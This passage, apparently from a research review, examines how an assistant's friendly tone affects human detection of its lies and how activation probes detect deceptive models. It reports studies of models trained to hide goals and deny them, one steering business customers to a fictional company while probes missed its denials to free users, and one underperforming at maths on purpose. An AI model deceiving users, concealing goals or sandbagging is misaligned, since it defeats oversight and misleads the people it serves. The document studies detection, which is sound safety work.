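Classifiers also did worse on new data, by an average of 4.7 points. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, had already found that features which indicated deception in one collection of texts failed to do so in texts on other subjects. They suggest that deception leaves no trace in writing style that is consistent across different content. If they are right, there is no general deceptive tone for software to detect, even in a speaker whose tone varies.

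The review covered only human deception. The classifier trained on RogueAI games reached a similar accuracy, 75.6%, but its task was easier because it only had to pick which one of two agents was deceptive.

Software can also mistake tone for evidence of honesty or dishonesty, as people do. Miah and colleagues tested whether three language models could tell truthful from untruthful transcripts of people describing someone they liked or disliked. With labelled examples but no further training, the best model was right only 57% of the time. One truthful speaker called a friend "the sweetest person I've met in the whole entire world", and a model treated the superlatives as a sign of lying. It described another speaker's sincere praise for a roommate as "overly rehearsed and insincere".

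Miah and colleagues report that such mistakes were frequent, but that the opposite error also occurred. One model accepted a speaker's expressions of sorrow as genuine in a courtroom statement labelled deceptive. The models gave their reasons after their verdicts, so the explanations may not show what led to the mistakes.

If an assistant praises everyone, a judge that treats praise as a sign of lying would flag most of its replies, including the honest ones. Human listeners tend to make the opposite mistake and trust ingratiating speakers more.

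### Reading a model's activations

When two assistants write the same sentence, one honestly and the other deceptively, the models' activations may still differ. The simplest tool for finding such a difference is a linear probe. Researchers run a model on many honest and deceptive answers, record its activations, and choose a weight for each activation so that deceptive answers tend to get higher total scores:

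score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights and b is a constant. The probe classifies a new answer as deceptive if its score passes a threshold. The probe is trained directly on examples of honesty and deception, whereas an emotion vector represents a feeling that may or may not accompany a lie.

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had six models argue for correct or incorrect answers to exam questions on subjects such as nutrition and law. The models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, but were right 70–80% of the time on larger ones and more than 90% of the time on a larger model with extra training in reasoning. They worked best about two-thirds of the way through a model's layers.

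Boxo and colleagues tested how widely the information was spread by repeatedly removing the pattern a probe had used and training another. In two of the larger models, they found nearly 100 directions that carried information about deception. But the models had argued for wrong answers because the researchers told them to, and Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that this may not capture true deception. A probe that recognises an instructed bad argument may miss a lie the model tells to serve its own goals.

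*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of identical wording. The researchers studied models that they or others had trained to pursue hidden goals and deny having them. They asked two of these models about a goal that only one of them had. Both denied having it, so the same denial was a lie from one model and true from the other.

The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials, a d′ of about 3.4. If 5% of denials were lies, about 62% of the flagged denials would be lies. A person or program judging from the denial alone would have a d′ of zero. This is the best evidence that detection can succeed when neither the tone nor the words reveal anything.

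Hollinsworth and colleagues used a probe that is more complex than a linear one and combines activations from several layers and many words. They trained it on about 153,000 conversations, about half of which contained a false statement, usually one that contradicted something earlier in the conversation. To test an answer, they often added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

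Researchers often report probe results as an AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher deception score to a randomly chosen lie than to a randomly chosen honest answer. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In tests on eight models with hidden goals, the probe scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five and lower on the other three. Comparing the probabilities the model assigned to an admission and a denial worked about as well, with a median of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. Some of the information is therefore available without a probe, but not to a user who sees only the reply.

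The probe is meant to detect statements that the model believes are false. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not try to detect true but misleading statements, so the probe might miss misleading framing, where a cheerful tone can itself help create the false impression.

A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when its false-alarm rate is kept low. A probe described in *AgentDecept* had an AUROC of 0.979 for falsification, but it caught only 56.8% of cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. Even at the 2% rate, an honest agent would have about a 33% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in 20 turns, if false alarms were independent.

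That probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed records of what another model, Gemini, had done. The probe therefore had no direct access to anything Gemini represented internally but didn't write.

### When a probe measures something else

A probe can score well by detecting something that merely accompanies lying in its training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in eight earlier probes. They gave three language models 15 roles whose beliefs conflict with the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers to factual questions.

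In the first version of the test, the false answers followed an instruction to play a role, while the true ones followed an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. To prevent this, the researchers also placed both kinds of answer after the same role-play instruction.

In another test, the true answer broke a formatting rule and the false one obeyed it. For example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank true answers as more deceptive than false ones.

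| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same role-play instruction | True answer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and dishonest answers in the same conversation | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, including answers that defy instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

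All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the formatting test, and the exception had failed the basic role-play test. They seem to have learned partly to tell obedience from disobedience. The last row shows a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained partly on cases where the model had instructions to answer incorrectly. They designed this training to prevent that confusion, so the probe's perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, but it also did best on the role-play answers. The researchers expect that other confusions remain undiscovered.

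If the honest answers in the training data were warmer than the deceptive ones, a probe might learn to detect warmth instead of deception. A friendly tone could then mislead the probe much as it misleads people. None of the tests checked for this. Researchers could reduce the risk by training probes on warm and cold versions of both honest and deceptive answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites evidence that training on more varied styles can repair some probe failures.

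Role-play also makes it unclear whose beliefs a probe should test. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the default assistant's beliefs as a lie, so their ideal probe would flag a model playing a flat-earther at the user's request, even though this does not deceive the user.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found the opposite problem. They trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with users on the free service. The probe detected 94% of the false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts with free users may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. An inspector who tested only the free service could miss the deception.

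It can be unclear whether a test contains any lies. *Did you lie?* (2026) discusses how models trained to keep a secret may not hold the beliefs they are supposedly lying about. That may explain the worst result in *Telling FIBS*, an AUROC of 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of this behaviour, perhaps because the model then had evidence of its own goal.

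### What people do with an accusation

Ordinary users can't read a commercial assistant's activations, so they would have to rely on a verdict from the developer or an outside inspector. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to such verdicts. In the experiment, 373 people read statements, half of them deceptive, about events such as car accidents and operations. Each statement came with a verdict from a supposed AI lie detector, which participants believed was right either 54% or 89% of the time.

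The AI rated each statement from −50 (deceptive) to +50 (truthful), with scores nearer either end indicating greater confidence, and participants gave their own judgement on the same scale. On average, participants' ratings were 19 points closer to the truthful end than the AI's when it rated a statement deceptive, but only 5 points closer to the deceptive end when it rated a statement truthful. Participants differed more from the AI when it rated a statement deceptive with greater confidence.

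The scale may explain part of this effect, because an unsure participant who answers near the middle will be further from a confident verdict than from a hesitant one. But the same would apply to verdicts of truth, and the distance between those and people's answers did not change significantly with the AI's confidence.

Overruling the better detector made the results worse. The detector had an AUROC of 0.90 on its own, while people who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. By the formula used for RogueAI, d′ fell from about 1.8 to 1.0. With the weaker detector, people scored 0.57 and the detector alone scored 0.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

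Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest and hesitate to accuse them because a false accusation has social consequences. Overconfidence also seems to contribute, since participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies departed further from its verdicts. The participants judged only statements made by people, however. Users might accept an accusation against an AI assistant more readily because it has no reputation or feelings to hurt, or they might defend an assistant they have come to like.

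Seeking a verdict may also make people more willing to accept it. Loconte and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by von Schenk and colleagues in which people who chose to see an algorithm's predictions were more likely to follow a prediction of lying than people who saw the predictions automatically. The people who clicked in Liao and Sundar's study may also have been more willing to change their minds.

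A detector's warnings are less reliable when lies are rare. In the experiment, where half the statements were lies, the better detector's warnings were right about 89% of the time. If only 5% were lies and the detector were equally accurate on lies and truths, its warnings would be right about 30% of the time. A user who saw such a warning about a medical answer would have good reason to look up the claim, but not to conclude that the assistant had lied.

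## How can the effect of friendliness on detection be measured?

No published experiment appears to vary both an assistant's tone and whether it deliberately deceives in a way that would test the concealment view against the contrast view. Yazan and colleagues tested warm and neutral versions of the same right and wrong answers, but the wrong answers were a model's mistakes. Pak and colleagues used fabricated answers, but each of their chatbots kept one manner throughout. Neither compared a steady manner with a changing one, which is what the two views disagree about.

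### Why counting caught lies is not enough

Suppose researchers compare a neutral assistant with a friendly one. Friendliness could have either of two effects, which the invented results below illustrate. H is again the share of deceptive answers that people call deceptive, and F is the share of honest answers that people call deceptive.

| Assistant | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 30% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
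| Friendly, people suspect less | 35% | 18% | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Friendly, people discriminate less | 40% | 30% | 0.27 | 0.39 |

People in the middle row have only become less suspicious, while those in the bottom row have lost half their ability to tell deceptive answers from honest ones. But a study that reported only H would show more harm in the middle row, because people there catch 35% of the lies, compared with 40% in the bottom row.

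Percentage correct is a better measure when half the answers are deceptive. It would then be 60% for the neutral assistant, 58.5% in the middle row and 55% in the bottom row. If only 5% of answers were deceptive, the same people would be right 69%, 80% and 68.5% of the time, so the assistant in the middle row, which made them less suspicious, would seem to have made them better judges. *Deceptively simple*, a paper on how to study lie detection, points out that anyone who tends to believe people scores well when most messages are true.

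Even c can be misleading. In the bottom row, c rises from 0.26 to 0.39, although people accuse honest answers just as often as they did with the neutral assistant. This happens because c measures the threshold from the midpoint between honest and deceptive answers, and that midpoint moves when d′ falls. A researcher who looked only at c might conclude that people had become more trusting.

*How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* compared such measures using 32,776 judgements from 14 earlier experiments. Percentage correct and sensitivity were almost perfectly correlated, but the raw and signal-detection measures of bias diverged. Researchers should therefore publish H and F so that readers can calculate the other measures.

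### An experiment that would separate the two views

Participants could spend a week using a shopping assistant to choose between household products that the researchers have invented. For each of 100 questions, the researchers would write down the true facts and prepare an honest answer and a deceptive one. The deceptive answers would serve a hidden goal of selling one company's products. Half would hide a fault in that company's product and half would invent a fault in a rival's, and the honest answers would contain the same mixture of good and bad news. Without this balance, people who distrust good news could seem skilled at detecting deception.

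A language model then rewrites every answer in several styles without changing the facts, as in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. They also removed a few words or links so that the right and wrong answers to a question had a similar structure.

Checkers who don't know the study's purpose should confirm that all versions make the same claims with the same certainty. Pak and colleagues' polite wording may have hinted at which answers were false. The number of details should also stay the same. Levine treats the number of details as a cue and their meaning as content, so dropping a detail may change both.

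Each participant uses one of three assistants. One is always friendly, and another is always neutral. The third varies its tone with the content, sounding grave about a safety recall and cheerful about a bargain.

To make the varying tone realistic, the researchers let the model write honest and deceptive answers without style instructions. Raters score the warmth of each answer without knowing which are deceptive. The assistant with the varying tone then reproduces those differences in warmth, with its average warmth adjusted to match the constantly friendly assistant's.

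These ratings already test the concealment view. If deceptive answers are as warm as honest answers containing similar news, and their warmth varies in the same way, the model's natural warmth provides no cue that a steady manner could hide. If the ratings differ, the concealment view predicts a lower d′ for the constantly friendly assistant than for the varying one. These two assistants have the same average warmth, so comparing them isolates steadiness. Comparing the friendly assistant with the neutral one isolates the level of warmth, which seems more likely to affect c.

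Testing the contrast view requires another condition, because a perfectly constant manner has no breaks for people to notice. In two more groups, the assistant is friendly but turns curt in five of the 40 answers each person judges. Eight of the 40 answers are deceptive.

| Breaks in tone | Curt deceptive answers | Curt honest answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to deception | 4 of 8 | 1 of 32 | 16 |
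| Random | 1 of 8 | 4 of 32 | 1 |

When breaks in friendliness are tied to deception, someone who flagged only the curt answers would catch half the lies and wrongly flag 3% of the honest answers. With random breaks, the same person would flag 12.5% of both the lies and the honest answers.

The contrast view predicts that people will have a higher d′ when breaks in tone are tied to deception than when the tone varies naturally. If people flag curt answers just as often when the breaks are random, they are reacting to anything unusual and will make false accusations whenever a break has an innocent cause. A higher d′ when breaks are tied to deception would show only that people can use such a cue. The preliminary ratings would show whether the model's own tone provides one.

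For the analysis, Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, recommend a single statistical model of every judgement instead of a score for each person. For a neutral and a friendly assistant, it could look like this:

z(P) = −c + d′L − aW + bLW

P is the probability that a person calls an answer deceptive. L is 0.5 for a deceptive answer and −0.5 for an honest one, and W is 1 for the friendly assistant and 0 for the neutral one. The values of c and d′ are those for the neutral assistant, and friendliness changes them by a and b, respectively. The full model also allows for differences between people and between answers. To test the effect of constant friendliness, W would instead be 1 for the constantly friendly assistant and 0 for the one whose friendliness varies. On the concealment view, b should then be negative.

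Yazan and colleagues used a similar model without a term like b, so they did not directly test whether warmth changed sensitivity. They also adjusted for participants' confidence and for how difficult participants thought each question was for the chatbot. Participants gave these ratings after seeing the chatbot's answers, so warmth could have influenced the ratings, and adjusting for them could hide or distort part of warmth's effect. The main analysis should adjust only for things that tone cannot have changed, such as age or earlier experience with chatbots.

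### How many people would it take?

Suppose each person judges only one answer, which is either honest or deceptive and comes from either a neutral or a friendly assistant. That makes four groups, or cells. The researchers want to detect a fall in H − F from 20 percentage points to 10, as between the top and bottom rows of the first table. They want an 80% chance of finding a real effect of this size (80% power), using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of people needed in each cell is:

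n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.21 + 0.24 + 0.21) / 0.10² ≈ 714

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Each number in the second bracket is p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no judgement when a share p of people say "deceptive". The final 0.10 is the fall we want to detect. Four cells would need 2,856 people in total.

H − F is an imperfect substitute for d′ because it can fall when sensitivity hasn't, as it does from 20 points to 17 in the middle row of the first table. Testing the change in d′ directly takes slightly more people than testing H − F, about 814 per cell or 3,250 in total. Detecting the rise in c from 0.26 to 0.65 in the same row would take only about 93 per cell, or 370 in total. Showing that friendliness makes people more trusting is therefore much easier than showing that it makes them worse at telling deception from honesty.

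The existing experiments on tone had 120 to 224 participants, although most collected several judgements from each. Samples of this size leave uncertainty in the results, including those from Yazan and colleagues. In their experiment, the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of accepting the neutral chatbot's answer were 1.71 higher when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Warmth reduced that difference by 0.06.

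If the errors in the two estimates behind that figure are independent, its 95% range is about −1.0 to +0.9, so warmth could have removed more than half of people's sensitivity or increased it by half. The true range may be narrower because the same people judged both kinds of answer, but the small estimated change is weak evidence that sensitivity stayed the same.

The calculation also assumes that people can detect some deception when friendliness isn't a factor. In the studies that Bond and DePaulo collected, people called 47% of lies and 39% of truths deceptive, a gap of only eight points. To show that friendliness had halved that gap, researchers would need about 4,800 people per cell, or more than 19,000 in total. If people can hardly detect the deception even without friendliness, an experiment of ordinary size will find no loss of detection whether or not the concealment view is right.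 A pilot study should therefore confirm that people can sometimes spot the deceptive answers.

### Several judgements from each person

Asking each person to judge many answers greatly reduces these numbers. It also lets researchers compare the same person's reactions to honest and deceptive answers, so general suspiciousness largely cancels out of d′.

In the proposed experiment, each person judges 8 deceptive and 32 honest answers. If all judgements were independent, about 62 people per group would be enough to detect the fall in d′ from 0.52 to 0.27. If d′ varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.3, the number rises to about 84.

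The effect of friendliness also varies between answers, since a friendly rewrite may make one lie more convincing and another less so. Suppose these effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the same scale. If everyone judged the same 40 answers, this variation alone would give the estimated change in d′ a standard error of 0.12. Detecting the fall with 80% power requires a standard error of no more than 0.09, so no number of participants would be enough.

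Drawing each person's 40 answers at random from the pool of 100 questions reduces this part of the standard error to about 0.04. The experiment then needs about 108 people per group, or 540 in five groups. Yazan and colleagues excluded 32 of their 231 participants for inattentive or low-effort responses. If the researchers had to exclude a similar share, they would need to recruit about 630 people, and probably more because some would drop out during the week.

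Research on human lies supports using more messages. In *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*, Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021) simulated smaller studies by repeatedly sampling from a large experiment in which 50 people judged one another. When each simulated study had 1,000 judgements of a single speaker, the standard deviation of average accuracy across studies was 6 percentage points. It was about 2 points when the 1,000 judgements came from 50 people each judging 20 speakers.

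They recommend collecting more than one judgement per person and at least 500 in total. That advice is mainly meant to produce a stable average, and 500 judgements would be far too few to detect a change in d′ of the size discussed here.

Their data also suggest that researchers need many participants to estimate trust (c) well, while estimating sensitivity (d′) depends more on having many messages. The 50 judges varied little in accuracy, with a standard deviation of 3 points, but three times as much in how often they believed people. A study of AI assistants probably needs many answers rather than many assistants, since *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message* found that messages differed in how detectable they were but speakers did not.

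Averaging over the messages can make a result look more certain than it is. In *Some Evidence That Truth-Tellers Are More Attractive Than Liars*, the first study supported its hypotheses when the researchers averaged over recordings, but not when their analysis allowed for differences between recordings. Larger studies found the same result, so the finding from the averaged analysis was not false.

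Allowing for those differences often leaves more uncertainty than researchers expect. Zloteanu and Vuorre illustrate their method with artificial data modelled on a real experiment, in which 106 people each judged 40 videos. Even with 4,240 judgements, the plausible range for average d′ was −0.35 to 0.38. Their comparisons between groups with different training were clearer, probably because all the groups judged the same videos. The proposed experiment shares this advantage because every group draws on the same questions and facts.

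### Threats to validity

Existing studies differ in how often people encountered misleading material, what might have made them suspicious, and how long they had to learn the AI's usual manner. The table includes *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study in which people followed a chatbot's advice on computer security.

| Study | Misleading material | Reasons for suspicion | Contact with the AI |
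|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues | 3 of 6 answers | Rated how hard each question was for the chatbot | Six questions |
| Pak and colleagues | 9 of 30 answers | Saw after each question whether they were right | 30 questions |
| Candussio and colleagues | One of two agents | Knew that exactly one might lie | 5.5 questions on average |
| Salvi and colleagues | A fifth of the books were sponsored | No warning for most participants | One conversation |
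| Gressel and colleagues | One of two partners was an AI | No warning | One week |
| *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* | Last 2 of 5 tasks | No warning | Five tasks |

People can learn to be suspicious when deception is frequent, so their threshold may be lower in the laboratory than at home. The proposed experiment has this problem too, because a fifth of the judged answers are deceptive. Lowering the rate to 5% would leave only two deceptive answers per person and raise the number of people needed from about 108 to about 290 per group. The lower rate is probably worth using in a follow-up study, once researchers know whether friendliness affects detection.

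Asking people whether an answer is honest also makes them think about deception. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* argues that without such questions, people often don't consider that someone might be lying, and they detect almost no lies as they hear them. In the proposed experiment, participants could instead either rely on each answer or pay a few pence to see an independent test report. Paying would count as flagging the answer.

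People might also pay because they suspect an honest mistake, so the researchers should ask them at the end whether anything seemed wrong and only then whether the assistant had tried to mislead them.

Researchers could warn a random half of each group at the start to measure how far suspicion changes the results. The warning may have little effect on accuracy. *Unconscious deception detection measured by finger skin temperature and indirect veracity judgments* found no significant difference in accuracy between judgements made with and without forewarning. But that study's researchers asked directly whether the speaker was telling the truth, which could have made even unwarned people suspicious.

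People also need time to learn an assistant's baseline. The computer-security study is a useful model because participants completed three tasks with a benign chatbot before the researchers secretly replaced it with one that gave bad advice. The researchers varied the order of the topics, but the bad advice always came last, when participants were more experienced and perhaps more tired.

In the proposed experiment, the assistant could be honest for the first three days and start deceiving on the fourth. An additional group could have an assistant that stays honest all week. If that group also becomes more suspicious towards the end, the cause is time and not deception. A week is still much shorter than the months many people spend with an assistant.

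A test that presents the same facts in every manner doesn't measure the loss of accuracy that Ibrahim and colleagues found in warmer models. In a separate comparison, researchers could let warm and neutral models write their own answers, then count how many answers were false and how many answers people accepted.

The most difficult problem is that the deception usually comes from the researchers' instructions. A model told to play a liar may hedge or ask questions because it is imitating fictional liars, while a model that deceives to reach its own goal may sound quite different. Rewriting the answers removes most of these mannerisms from the friendly and neutral versions, but the varying assistant's tone is still based on the model's instructed lies. Researchers could reduce the problem by taking those ratings from models that learned to conceal a goal during training, or from recorded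 cases in which a model deceived someone without being told to.

Instructions can also leave it unclear which answers are deceptive. Candussio and colleagues allowed their deceptive agent to lie but did not require it to, so some of its answers may have been true. This makes the game more realistic, but labelling all of that agent's answers as deceptive would make H, F and d′ hard to interpret. Researchers who let a model choose when to deceive therefore have to check each answer against the facts before calculating these measures.
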